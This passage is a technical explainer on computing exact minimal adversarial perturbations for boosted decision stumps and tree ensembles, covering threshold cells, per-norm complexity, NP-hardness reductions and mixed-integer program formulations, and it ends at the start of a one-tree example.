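# Exact minimal adversarial examples for boosted trees: how to compute them, why they change few pixels, and how robust training changes their size

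## What a minimal adversarial example of a tree ensemble is

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but is misclassified. Most research concerns neural networks, but the problem arises for any classifier, including tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees and use the sum to choose a class. For a correctly classified input, the minimal adversarial example is the nearest input that the ensemble classifies differently. The difference between the two inputs is the minimal perturbation, and its size measures how far the original input is from being classified differently. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave a method for computing this perturbation exactly. Part of their motive was practical, because a spammer wants to get a message past a filter with as little effort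 as possible, and a distance between inputs can represent that effort.

Many of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each of the 784 pixels is one feature, usually scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST is useful here because pixels can vary independently and people can judge the changes to an image by eye. Trees that split on single pixels are not a natural choice for vision, though, because shifting an image slightly moves the digit onto different features.

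### Trees, stumps and boosting

A decision tree routes an input from its root to a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold, and the result determines which branch the input follows. A tree with a single comparison is a stump. In the notation of *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019), a stump on feature $i$ with threshold $b$ outputs $w_l + w_r\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \ge b]$, which is $w_l$ when $x_i < b$ and $w_l + w_r$ otherwise.

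The ensemble's output is the sum $F(x) = f_1(x) + \dots + f_T(x)$, and the sign of $F$ is the predicted class, +1 or −1. Here is a toy ensemble on two pixels:

- Tree 1, a stump: +0.4 if $x_1 < 0.5$, otherwise −0.1.
- Tree 2, a stump: +0.3 if $x_2 < 0.6$, otherwise −0.3.
- Tree 3, of depth two: +0.2 if $x_1 < 0.6$; otherwise −0.3 if $x_2 < 0.6$ and +0.5 if not.

For the input $x = (0.3, 0.4)$, the trees output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so $F(x) = 0.9$ and the prediction is +1. The margin is the true label $y$ times $F(x)$, and a positive margin means the prediction is correct. If $y = +1$, the margin here is 0.9.

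Boosting is a way of choosing the trees. Fitting all of them at once is intractable, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains, so the training algorithm keeps the existing trees fixed and adds one new tree at a time, each fitted to reduce the loss that remains. Under the exponential loss $\exp(-yF(x))$, which Andriushchenko and Hein use, this has a neat form. Adding a tree $f$ changes the loss on a training example to

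$$\exp(-y(F(x)+f(x))) = \exp(-yF(x))\,\exp(-yf(x)),$$

so the first factor acts as a fixed weight on that example while the algorithm fits $f$. An example with margin 0.9 gets weight 0.41 and one with margin −0.1 gets weight 1.11, so the next tree has about 2.7 times as much to gain from the second. Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016), the software behind many of the ensembles in this literature, adds a penalty on the complexity of the trees. It is still under active development: XGBoost (2026) announced version 3.3.0 in July 2026.

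That loss does not depend on how far an image's pixel values are from the trees' thresholds. A training image with margin 0.9 contributes the same amount whether the nearest threshold is 0.3 or 0.001 away from its pixel value. Ordinary boosting therefore leaves this distance to chance, while robust training takes it into account.

### The problem, and four ways to measure a change

For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and $d$ features, the minimal perturbation solves

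$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad y\,F(x+\delta) \le 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first constraint requires the margin to be zero or negative, so a tie counts as an error. The second keeps every pixel in its legal range. If the model already misclassifies $x$, then $\delta = 0$ satisfies both constraints and the minimum is zero, which is why Kantchelian and colleagues started only from images that their models classified correctly.

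The subscript $p$ stands for the choice of norm. For $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4)$ the sizes are:

| Norm | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 |
| L1 | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest of 0.3, 0 and 0.4 | 0.4 |

L0 counts the features changed, regardless of how much each one changes, so its minima alter few pixels and may turn a black one white. L1 adds up the absolute changes, which also favours localised changes but limits their size. L2 squares each change before adding, so two moderate changes can give a smaller distance than one large one. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so once one pixel has changed by 0.4, every other pixel can change by up to 0.4 without increasing the distance. These differences require features with a continuous range. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that on yes-or-no features,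 L1 and L2 carry no information beyond L0, and the L-infinity minimum is always 1.

A ten-class model computes one sum of trees per class and predicts the class with the largest sum. The difference between two of these sums is also a sum of trees, so one can solve the two-class problem between the predicted class and each other class, then keep the smallest perturbation.

### Threshold cells

The usual attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the output with respect to the input. They can't use the gradient of a tree ensemble, which is zero between thresholds and does not exist at the thresholds, where the output jumps. In the toy example, moving both pixels from (0.3, 0.4) in any direction by less than 0.2 leaves $F$ at exactly 0.9.

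The ensemble's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of boxes, here called threshold cells. Every comparison has the same result throughout a cell, so each tree sends all inputs in that cell to the same leaf, and the sum is constant there. The toy ensemble has two thresholds on $x_1$ and one on $x_2$, which makes six cells. The last column gives the smallest change that moves (0.3, 0.4) into each cell.

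| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F$ | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.6 | 0.9 | (0, 0) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | below 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.2, 0) |
| 0.6 or more | below 0.6 | −0.1 | (0.3, 0) |
| below 0.5 | 0.6 or more | 0.3 | (0, 0.2) |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 or more | −0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) |
| 0.6 or more | 0.6 or more | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.2) |

Two cells have a negative output, so there are two candidates. The change (0.3, 0) has L0 size 1 and size 0.3 in the other three norms. The change (0.2, 0.2) has L0 size 2, L1 size 0.4, L2 size 0.28 and L-infinity size 0.2. The first change is therefore minimal under L0 and L1, and the second is minimal under L2 and L-infinity. The last row shows that going further in a direction that worked can undo the effect, because once $x_2$ has reached 0.6, pushing $x_1$ past 0.6 as well brings back the original class.

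The nearest point of a cell is easy to find because each feature can be treated separately. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule: a feature already within the cell's range keeps its value, one above the range moves down to the upper edge, and one below it moves up to the lower edge. Each feature moves as little as possible, so the same point is nearest in all four norms, and finding it takes time proportional to the number of features. A minimal perturbation therefore never needs to move a feature to any value other than a threshold.

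A search over uncountably many inputs thus becomes a search over finitely many boxes. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which applies the idea to models of ground movement, treats this finite partition as the key insight behind exact checking. However, there can be far too many boxes to list. If feature $i$ has $K_i$ distinct thresholds, the grid has $(K_1+1)(K_2+1)\cdots(K_d+1)$ boxes, so a single threshold on each of MNIST's 784 pixels already gives $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. For deeper trees, the problem is NP-hard in general.

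### When the minimum is only a limit

For a different input, (0.7, 0.4), with true label −1, the toy ensemble outputs −0.1, which is correct. The nearest cell where the prediction flips is the neighbouring one with lower $x_1$, where the output is 0.4. In that cell, $x_1$ runs from 0.5 up to but not including 0.6, because tree 3 tests whether $x_1 < 0.6$. Lowering $x_1$ by exactly 0.1 therefore fails, but lowering it by 0.1001 or 0.10001 works. So there is no smallest successful change, only an infimum (the greatest number that no successful change goes below), which is 0.1 here.

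The gap is negligibly small, but a program that places the feature exactly on the threshold will return an "adversarial example" that the model still classifies correctly. To avoid this, Kantchelian and colleagues step past the threshold by 0.0001, about the numerical tolerance of their solver, and Andriushchenko and Hein use the smallest offset the arithmetic allows. Whether upward or downward moves need the offset depends on which side an input equal to the threshold goes to. In the toy ensemble it goes to the upper side, so downward moves need the offset, whereas Chen and colleagues send it to the lower side, so upward moves do.

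Pixels in digital images take whole-number values from 0 to 255. On that scale, the L-infinity minimum is attained and is a whole number. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses this to tell when lower bounds are close enough to the answer. One grey level is about 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1, roughly forty times the guard value above, so a continuous solution may describe an image that an ordinary file can't store.

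### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact minima

An attack is any procedure that searches for a perturbation that changes the model's prediction. If an attack finds one of size 0.15, then 0.15 is an upper bound on the minimum size, which anyone can verify by running the model on the altered input. A smaller perturbation, such as one of size 0.05, might also change the prediction.

A lower bound is a claim that no change smaller than a given size, say 0.04, alters the class. Because the claim applies to every input in a neighbourhood, proving it takes an argument that covers every cell within reach, rather than a single example. The search for such arguments is called verification. A working perturbation of size $r$, together with a proof that nothing smaller works, shows that $r$ is the exact minimum. If no working perturbation attains the minimum, the exact answer is the infimum, which working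 perturbations can approach as closely as one likes.

Chen and colleagues report all three quantities for a boosted ensemble trained in the ordinary way to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6. Averaged over 500 test images, the L-infinity size was 0.152 (roughly 39 grey levels) according to an attack, 0.046 (roughly 12) according to their lower bound, and 0.057 (roughly 15) exactly. The attack therefore overstated the model's robustness by a factor of almost three, while the lower bound understated it by about a fifth.

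Robust test error is the share of test inputs that the model already misclassifies or that a change within a given radius can push into the wrong class. An attack that misses such a change undercounts these errors, so attacks give a lower bound on robust test error, even though they give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Exact minima are slow to compute but worth having, mainly because they depend only on the model, while an attack's result also depends on how well the attack searches. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) ran five attacks on one ordinarily trained ten-class MNIST model. Their own attack, which exploits the structure of the trees, found changes with an average L-infinity size of 0.029. Three attacks that only query the model averaged 0.056, 0.117 and 0.195. A fifth, which searches near training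 images of other classes, averaged 0.983, almost the full range of a pixel. The exact minimum averaged 0.014, so the best attack overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about two and the worst by a factor of about seventy. These ratios are approximate because the exact method took about six minutes per image and was run on only 50 images, while the attacks were run on 500.

Exact minima also indicate which features decide a case. Kantchelian and colleagues counted how often each pixel changed in the L0 solutions for their test digits and mapped the counts to show which pixels each model relies on. Chen and colleagues moved one pixel at a time and recorded how far it could go with the class provably unchanged; some pixels could take any value from 0 to 1. Both approaches can disagree with a minimum in another norm. In the toy ensemble, changing $x_2$ alone cannot flip the input (0.3,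 0.4), since the output never falls below 0.3, so testing one feature at a time would mark $x_2$ as irrelevant. The L0 minimum also leaves $x_2$ unchanged, but the L2 and L-infinity minima both change it, because $x_1$ then has to move only 0.2 instead of 0.3.

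## Finding the exact minimum for boosted stumps

The minimal L-infinity perturbation for a sum of stumps can be computed efficiently, even though the number of threshold cells can be very large. Andriushchenko and Hein's method relies on each stump testing a single feature. For a fixed radius $r$, it finds the lowest margin that any perturbation of L-infinity size at most $r$ can produce, here called the worst margin at $r$. It repeats this with larger values of $r$ until the worst margin is no longer positive.

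### The worst margin at a fixed radius

Let $S_k$ be the set of stumps that split on feature $k$. The worst margin is

$$H(r) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} y\,F(x+\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{|\delta_k| \le r}\ \sum_{s \in S_k} y\,f_s(x_k+\delta_k).$$

The second equality replaces a joint search over all features with a separate minimization for each one. It holds because each inner sum depends on one feature, and an L-infinity limit of $r$ on the whole perturbation is the same as a limit of $r$ on each feature, so changing one feature doesn't restrict how far the others can change. An attacker can therefore choose the worst value for each feature independently. In general, the minimum of a sum can be larger than the sum of the separate minima, because a change that lowers one term may raise another. With one threshold on each of MNIST's 784 pixels, the separate minimizations take 784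 comparisons between two values, instead of a search through $2^{784}$ cells.

The remaining problem has one variable, the pixel's new value. Each stump contributes its $w_l$ whatever that value is, so only the $w_r$ parts affect the choice. The new value determines only which thresholds lie at or below it, and each of those contributes $y\,w_r$.

Andriushchenko and Hein's routine first merges stumps that share a threshold. It then sorts the thresholds the pixel can cross, those with $x_k - r < b \le x_k + r$. It sweeps upwards from the left end of the interval, $x_k - r$, with a running total that starts at 0, and adds $y\,w_r$ at each threshold. It stores the position where the total was lowest.

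Take a pixel with value 0.40, a label of +1 and a radius of 0.15, so that the pixel can go anywhere from 0.25 to 0.55. Suppose four stumps split on it, at 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70, with $w_r$ equal to +0.2, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.9. The threshold at 0.70 is out of reach. The sweep gives:

| New pixel value | Running total |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 (contains the original value) | +0.2 |
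| 0.45 to 0.50 | −0.3 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | +0.1 |

The lowest total is −0.3, so the worst move raises the pixel by 0.05 and reduces the margin by 0.5. Raising the pixel by another 0.05 would restore 0.4 of that. Checking only the two ends of the interval would therefore miss the worst case, since the left end reduces the margin by 0.2 and the right end by 0.1.

The sweep can ignore thresholds outside the interval. The pixel's value stays above the low ones and below the high ones, so their stumps add the same amount to every option. Those stumps count afterwards, when the routine evaluates all the pixel's stumps at the chosen value to get the pixel's contribution to $H(r)$. That contribution has to include the factor $y$, which the printed listing omits, so an implementation needs to restore it for inputs labelled −1.

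The interval can also extend below 0 or above 1. This is harmless if every threshold is greater than 0 and at most 1, because clipping the pixel to [0, 1] then leaves it in the same cell.

Computing the worst margin at one radius takes $O(T \log T)$ time, because it requires sorting at most $T$ thresholds across all features, and the rest takes a single pass.

### Raising the radius

As $r$ grows, $H(r)$ stays constant until some pixel can cross another threshold, because until then every pixel has the same set of possible outputs. With $T$ stumps, there are at most $T$ radii where this happens. The outer part sorts these radii together with 0 and computes the worst margin at each, from smallest to largest. It stops at the first radius where the worst margin is zero or negative. If that radius is 0, the model already misclassified the input. If the list runs out, no perturbation changes the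 class.

Let $r^*$ be the radius where the search stops and $r'$ the one it tested just before. To see that $r^*$ is minimal, suppose that some perturbation of a smaller size $s$ also changed the class, so that $H(s) \le 0$. There are two cases:

- If $s \le r'$, every perturbation available at $s$ is also available at $r'$. Then $H(r') \le H(s) \le 0$, and the search would have stopped at $r'$ or earlier.
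- If $s$ lies between $r'$ and $r^*$, no threshold comes into reach between $r'$ and $s$. Then $H(s) = H(r')$, which is positive because the search went on.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such perturbation exists. The pixel values that the inner part stored at $r^*$ form a perturbation of that size that changes the class, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. The argument relies on $H$ never rising as the radius grows. It doesn't assume that pushing a pixel further always does more damage, which the single-pixel example shows to be false.

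Evaluating $H$ at up to $T+1$ radii, in $O(T \log T)$ time each, finds the exact minimum in $O(T^2 \log T)$ time, the complexity that Andriushchenko and Hein state. Since $H$ never increases with the radius, bisection on the sorted list finds the same radius after about $\log_2 T$ evaluations. Another method updates $H$ from one radius to the next instead of recomputing it. When a threshold comes into reach, it opens one new cell for its pixel, and the total in that cell differs from the total in the neighboring cell by that threshold's $y\,w_r$. Comparing the new total with the pixel's lowest so far updates $H$ in constant time, so the whole search takes $O(T \log T)$ time with a single sort by distance. These speedups hardly matter for ensembles of a few hundred stumps.

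### An example with four pixels

Let $x = (0.00,\ 1.00,\ 0.50,\ 0.20)$ with $y = +1$, and let one stump split on each pixel.

| Pixel | Value | Stump | Score now | Threshold in reach | Effect of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.4 below 0.01, else −0.4 | +0.4 | from 0.01 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.3 below 0.98, else +0.3 | +0.3 | just above 0.02 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.6 below 0.30, else +0.6 | +0.6 | just above 0.20 | −1.2 |
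| 4 | 0.20 | −0.2 below 0.25, else +0.2 | −0.2 | from 0.05 | +0.4 |

The scores add up to a margin of 1.1. At radius 0.01, pixel 1 can reach its threshold, and the worst margin falls to 0.3. At exactly 0.02, pixel 2 can fall to 0.98, which still counts as the upper side of its threshold. Just above 0.02, pixel 2 can cross the threshold, the worst margin becomes −0.3, and the search stops. The infimum is 0.02, or about five grey levels, and the perturbation raises pixel 1 to 0.01 and lowers pixel 2 to just below 0.98.

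In this case, we can prove minimality by hand. If no pixel changes by more than 0.02, only pixel 1 can cross its threshold, so the margin is at least 0.3.

Pixel 3 has the most influence on the output but does not affect the minimum, because its value is 0.20 away from the threshold. Pixel 4 already counts against the correct class, so an attacker would not change it even at radius 0.05. If the search had continued to larger radii, the worst margin would have stayed at −0.3 until the radius was just above 0.20, then dropped to −1.5.

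Other perturbations of the same size work equally well. Pixel 1 could go to 0.02, and pixels 3 and 4 could each move by 0.02 without changing the output. The printed routine would move both pixels 3 and 4, because it starts each pixel at the left end of its interval and finds no lower value.

### Which side of the threshold needs the offset

The example depends on the difference between "at 0.02" and "just above 0.02", which the published pseudocode appears to handle incorrectly. In their appendix, Andriushchenko and Hein list the radii to test as $|b - x_k| + \nu\,\mathrm{sign}(b - x_k)$, where $\nu$ is as small as numerical precision allows. If the threshold $b$ is above the pixel value $x_k$, the sign is positive and the radius goes slightly past the threshold. If $b$ is below $x_k$, the sign is negative and the radius, $x_k - b - \nu$, falls slightly short of the threshold.

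In the four-pixel example, the printed rule would test 0.02 − ν for pixel 2. At that radius the pixel can fall only to 0.98 + ν, which is still above the threshold, so the worst margin stays at 0.3 and the search continues. The next radius is 0.05 + ν, for pixel 4. Pixel 2 can now cross its threshold as well, so the worst margin turns negative and the search would return a minimum of about 0.05, two and a half times the true value. The perturbation it returned would still change the class, but it would not be the smallest that does. If the decisive threshold had also been the most distant one, the search would have run out of radii without finding an adversarial example.

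For splits of the form $x_k \ge b$, the correct radii are

$$r = \begin{cases} b - x_k & \text{if } b > x_k, \\ x_k - b + \nu & \text{if } b \le x_k. \end{cases}$$

As in the toy ensemble, only downward moves need the offset. The second line also covers a pixel whose value equals a threshold, where any decrease crosses it. The printed rule gives such a threshold a radius of 0 and misses it. The corrected rule matches the test inside the inner routine, which accepts a threshold $b$ only if $x_k - r < b \le x_k + r$. With the offset, the proof of minimality holds to within $\nu$, which must be large enough that rounding doesn't erase it.

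The mistake may be only in the printed pseudocode. Ecosyste.ms' *provably-robust-boosting* (2019), a catalogue entry that reproduces the README of the paper's code, lists a notebook for generating the exact adversarial examples. Running that notebook on a model with a decisive threshold just below a pixel's value would show whether the released code has the same mistake. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's robust test errors, because computing them requires only the inner routine at one given radius, not the list.

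### Measured times

The standard alternative is to give the problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Andriushchenko and Hein timed both approaches on their own robustly trained stump ensembles. The table shows results for four of their eight datasets. Cod-rna is a dataset for recognising non-coding RNA, and the last row uses photographs of speed-limit signs.

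| Data | Features | Stumps | Radius | Test inputs | MILP solver | Stump method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 83 | 0.3 | 1,990 | 14.5 s | 48 ms |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | 784 | 274 | 0.3 | 2,027 | 37.7 s | 0.14 s |
| Cod-rna | 8 | 16 | 0.025 | 271,617 | 6.5 min | 69 ms |
| Signs, 30 or 70 | 3,072 | 227 | 0.031 | 930 | 20.9 s | 0.47 s |

Each time is for a whole test set at a single radius. On the digits 2 and 6, the stump method took about 0.02 milliseconds per image, compared with about 7 milliseconds for the solver. Across the eight datasets, the speed-up ranged from 45 times on the speed-limit signs to 5,655 times on cod-rna. The cod-rna ratio is probably so large partly because the solver needs a fixed time to set up a problem for each input, and 16 stumps make a very small problem.

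These figures are for computing robust test error, which only requires knowing whether some change within the radius flips the class. Finding the minimum for each image takes a little more work. With 83 stumps there are at most 84 radii to try, so if each took as long as the one that was timed, finding the exact minima for all 1,990 images would take about four seconds. The same estimate for cod-rna is a little over one second for more than a quarter of a million inputs.

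The solver was fast enough on ensembles of this size that a researcher who wants the exact minimum for a few images could use either method. The speedup matters more when the computation is repeated many times, as in robust training, which needs the worst margin of every training example each time it adds a stump.

### More than two classes

A model with $K$ classes reduces, as before, to a two-class problem between the correct class $y$ and each rival $c$. If $F_c$ is the sum of stumps for class $c$, the worst margin at radius $r$ is

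$$\min_{c \ne y}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r}\ \big[F_y(x+\delta) - F_c(x+\delta)\big].$$

If each class has $T$ stumps, the difference in brackets is a sum of $2T$ stumps, with the signs of the rival's outputs reversed, so the stump method applies unchanged. The smallest radius over the $K-1$ rivals is exact even if a third class scores higher than both, since the prediction has changed in that case too. MNIST has ten classes, so the method runs nine times per image.

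The calculation must subtract the rival's sum from the correct class's sum before minimising. Suppose a pixel has value 0.50 and can move by 0.10. The correct class scores 1.0 when the pixel is below 0.55 and 0.6 otherwise, while the rival scores 0.7 when it is below 0.45 and 0.3 otherwise. The difference starts at 0.7. Raising the pixel past 0.55 or lowering it past 0.45 reduces the difference to 0.3, which is still positive, so the input is safe. Taking the correct class's lowest score and the rival's highest score separately would give 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and wrongly mark the input as unsafe, because no single pixel value produces both scores.

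### L0, L1 and L2

The method relies on the L-infinity limit applying to each feature separately. Under L1 or L2, moving one pixel reduces how far the others can move. In *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is in each norm to decide whether some perturbation within a given radius changes the class that a stump ensemble predicts.

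| Norm | What the radius limits | Exact answer for $T$ stumps on $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | each feature's change, separately | $O(T \log T)$ |
| L0 | how many features change | $O(T + d \log d)$ |
| L1, L2 and any other $0 < p < \infty$ | a total shared by all features | NP-complete |

The L0 minimum is easy to compute even though the features share a limit. A changed feature counts as 1 however far it moves, so an attacker can give it whichever value lowers the margin most. Wang and colleagues compute the largest drop in the margin that each feature can cause on its own, then add up the $n$ largest drops to get the most that changing any $n$ features can lower the margin. In the four-pixel example, the largest drops are 0.8, 0.6, 1.2 and 0. Changing pixel 3 alone can take the margin from 1.1 to −0.1, so the L0 minimum is a single pixel, which has to move by just over 0.20.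 The L-infinity minimum changed pixels 1 and 2 instead.

Between these extremes, each threshold has its own price and all the crossings draw on one budget. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose items of different weights and values so as to reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. A small case shows why sorting no longer works. Let the margin be 0.9, and suppose that three pixels can lower it as follows:

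| Pixel | Distance to threshold | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Let the L1 radius be 0.70. Pixel A gives the largest drop in the margin, both in total and per unit of distance, but changing it first leaves only 0.30. That isn't enough to cross either of the other thresholds, so the margin stays at 0.3. Changing B and C together uses exactly 0.70 and lowers the margin to −0.1. The attacker therefore has to compare combinations of pixels, and with $d$ pixels there can be $2^d$ of them. Under L-infinity, each pixel can move by the full radius regardless of the others, so a radius of 0.35 is enough for both B and C to cross their thresholds. Under L0, every changed pixel counts equally, so taking the largest drops first is optimal.

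Wang and colleagues turn this resemblance into a proof. Given any knapsack problem with weights $w_i$, values $v_i$, weight limit $C$ and target value $D$, they build one stump per item, each on its own feature. Crossing the threshold of stump $i$ lowers the ensemble's output by $v_i$. The threshold lies at distance $w_i^{1/p}$ from the input, and the radius is $C^{1/p}$. A perturbation is within the radius when its changes, each raised to the power $p$, add up to at most $C$, so crossing threshold $i$ uses up exactly $w_i$ of the limit. The output starts at $D$, so a perturbation within the radius brings it to zero or below exactly when the items whose thresholds it crosses solve the knapsack problem. A fast exact method for stumps under L1 or L2 would therefore solve every knapsack problem fast, and no such method exists unless P = NP. The problem is also in NP, and so is NP-complete, because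 a proposed perturbation can be checked quickly by measuring it and running the model.

This concerns the worst case, and small ensembles are often manageable. On models with 20 stumps, Wang and colleagues solved the L1 problem exactly with a MILP in about a tenth of a second per image. They also adapted dynamic programming, a classic method for knapsack problems. It goes through the features one at a time and records the lowest output attainable for each amount of budget spent so far. Budgets are real numbers, so the method divides them into small steps and rounds in the attacker's favour. It can therefore flag a safe input as unsafe, but it never passes an unsafe one. For the digits 2 and 6, it gave a robust test error of 9.69%, compared with the exact 9.64%, and took 1.2 milliseconds per image instead of the MILP's 99. The gap in error was at most 0.1 percentage points on all five datasets.

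The same models give very different results under L0. Wang and colleagues had trained them for L-infinity robustness with Andriushchenko and Hein's method, but training against small changes to every feature gave little protection against a large change to one. Changing a single pixel was enough to cause an error on 26.4% of the test images of 2 and 6 (including those already misclassified) and 4.5% of the images of 1 and 5. On two medical datasets with ten features or fewer, the figures for changing one feature were 95.6% for breast cancer and 100% for diabetes.

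A similar division between norms appears in some ensembles of deeper trees. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024) train "large-spread" ensembles, in which any two thresholds that different trees place on the same feature are more than twice the attack radius apart. No feature value can then be within the radius of both thresholds, so perturbing one feature can affect at most one tree. The attack therefore splits up by tree, much as an attack on stumps splits up by feature. Under L-infinity the attacker picks the worst reachable leaf of each tree independently, so exact checking takes polynomial time. Under L1 or L2 the trees share one perturbation budget and the problem remains NP-hard, although Calzavara and colleagues give a knapsack-style algorithm that they found fast in practice. Ordinary boosting doesn't keep thresholds this far apart, so in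 most tree ensembles one feature can affect many trees at once, and a single leaf can depend on several features.

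## Finding the exact minimum for deeper trees

The stump method works because each feature contributes to the margin separately. This is no longer true when a tree tests two features on one path. In the toy ensemble, tree 3 tests $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is at least 0.6, so the effect of changing one pixel depends on the value of the other. At (0.3, 0.4) the output is 0.9. Raising only $x_1$ to 0.6 lowers it by 1.0, and raising only $x_2$ to 0.6 lowers it by 0.6. Adding these two effects gives a predicted output of −0.7 when both are raised, but the actual output at (0.6, 0.6) is 0.1, so the class does not change.

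The calculation can also miss an adversarial example. Suppose a tree outputs −1 when both pixels are at least 0.5 and +1 otherwise. From (0.4, 0.4), changing either pixel alone leaves the output at +1, so the separate minimisations find no way to lower it, even though raising both pixels by 0.1 changes the class.

The exact minimum is still easy to find for a single deep tree. Each leaf is a box of inputs, so one can list the leaves with the other class's sign, find the point in each box nearest the original input, and keep the closest. Adding trees together makes the problem hard. Ten trees with 16 leaves each allow $16^{10}$ combinations of leaves, about a trillion. Most are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, but a list of leaves doesn't directly show which combinations are possible and have a sum of the right sign.

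### Why the problem is NP-hard

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case by converting 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

The construction uses one feature per variable, and $x_i > 0.5$ stands for "variable $i$ is true". Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables one after another. A clause is false only when all three of its parts are false, so exactly one path through the tree corresponds to a false clause. That path's leaf outputs $-m$, where $m$ is the number of clauses, and the tree's other three leaves output $+1$.

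If an input satisfies every clause, all $m$ trees output +1 and the sum is $m$. If it violates at least one, the sum is at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. So the ensemble's output is positive for some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

For example, with the two clauses ($u$ or $v$ or $w$) and (not $u$ or not $v$ or $w$), the input (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) makes $u$ and $v$ true and $w$ false. The first tree outputs +1 and the second −2, so the sum is −1. Raising the third feature above 0.5 satisfies both clauses and brings the sum to 2, which flips the class. Such a change is easy to find for two clauses, but with hundreds of overlapping clauses, finding one means solving the 3-SAT problem.

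Deciding whether the ensemble assigns the other class to any input at all is NP-complete, because the problem is NP-hard and a proposed input is quick to check. Finding the nearest such input is therefore hard in every norm. Trees of depth three are enough for the proof, but for stumps the L0 and L-infinity minima are easy to compute.

A worst-case result doesn't determine how long a typical search takes, though, and boosting on real data does not produce trees designed to encode logic puzzles. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys the use of general-purpose solvers on machine-learning problems of this kind. It cites measurements showing that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined. The practical approach is therefore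 to describe the ensemble to such a solver as compactly as possible.

### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues describe the changed input $x'$ by the results of the ensemble's threshold tests, not by its feature values. For each distinct test $x'_k < \tau$ there is a binary variable $p$, equal to 1 if the test is true. Trees that contain the same test share the variable. If feature $k$ has thresholds $\tau_1 < \dots < \tau_K$, a value below one threshold is also below all the higher ones, so the program requires

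$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K.$$

This leaves $K+1$ possible settings, one for each interval between thresholds. The settings for all features together pick out one threshold cell.

Each leaf has a variable $l$ between 0 and 1, and the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. Two sets of constraints connect the leaves to the tests. At the root of a tree, the test is true exactly when the active leaf is on the true side:

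$$\sum_{\text{true side}} l \;=\; p \;=\; 1 - \sum_{\text{false side}} l.$$

At any lower node the equalities become inequalities:

$$\sum_{\text{true side}} l \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{false side}} l.$$

The looser form is necessary because the input may never reach that node. Both sums are then 0, and the test can be true or false.

Once every $p$ is 0 or 1, these constraints force exactly one leaf variable per tree to equal 1. The leaf variables can therefore stay continuous, and the solver only has to branch on the test variables, which speeds up the search.

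The class-change constraint multiplies each leaf's output $v_i$ by its variable and adds up the results over all trees. For an input whose original output is negative, it is

$$\sum_i v_i l_i \ge 0.$$

This constraint allows a sum of exactly zero, which Kantchelian and colleagues' classifier assigns to the original, negative class. An implementation can exclude these ties by requiring the sum to be at least some small positive number.

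The objective uses the fact that each interval has a fixed cost. Let $c_j$ be the cost of moving feature $k$ from its original value to the nearest point of interval $j$, counting the intervals from 0 at the bottom to $K$ at the top. The feature's contribution is

$$c_K + \sum_{i=1}^{K} (c_{i-1} - c_i)\,p_i.$$

In interval $j$, the tests above it are true and the rest are false, so the terms cancel in pairs and leave $c_j$. The norm affects only the costs:

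- For L0, $c_j$ is 0 in the feature's original interval and 1 in every other.
- For L1, it is the distance to the interval.
- For L2, it is the squared distance. The solver minimises the sum of squares, which has the same solution as minimising the length.
- For L-infinity, the program computes each feature's distance as for L1, requires it to be at most a new variable $b$, and minimises $b$.

The squares are constants computed in advance, so the L2 problem stays linear. The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble's. A thousand trees of depth four give at most 15,000 test variables and 16,000 leaf variables, far fewer than the threshold cells they describe. Linear constraints can also encode extra knowledge about the features. For example, if exactly one of several yes-or-no features must be "yes", one equation over their tests enforces this.

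### A one-tree example

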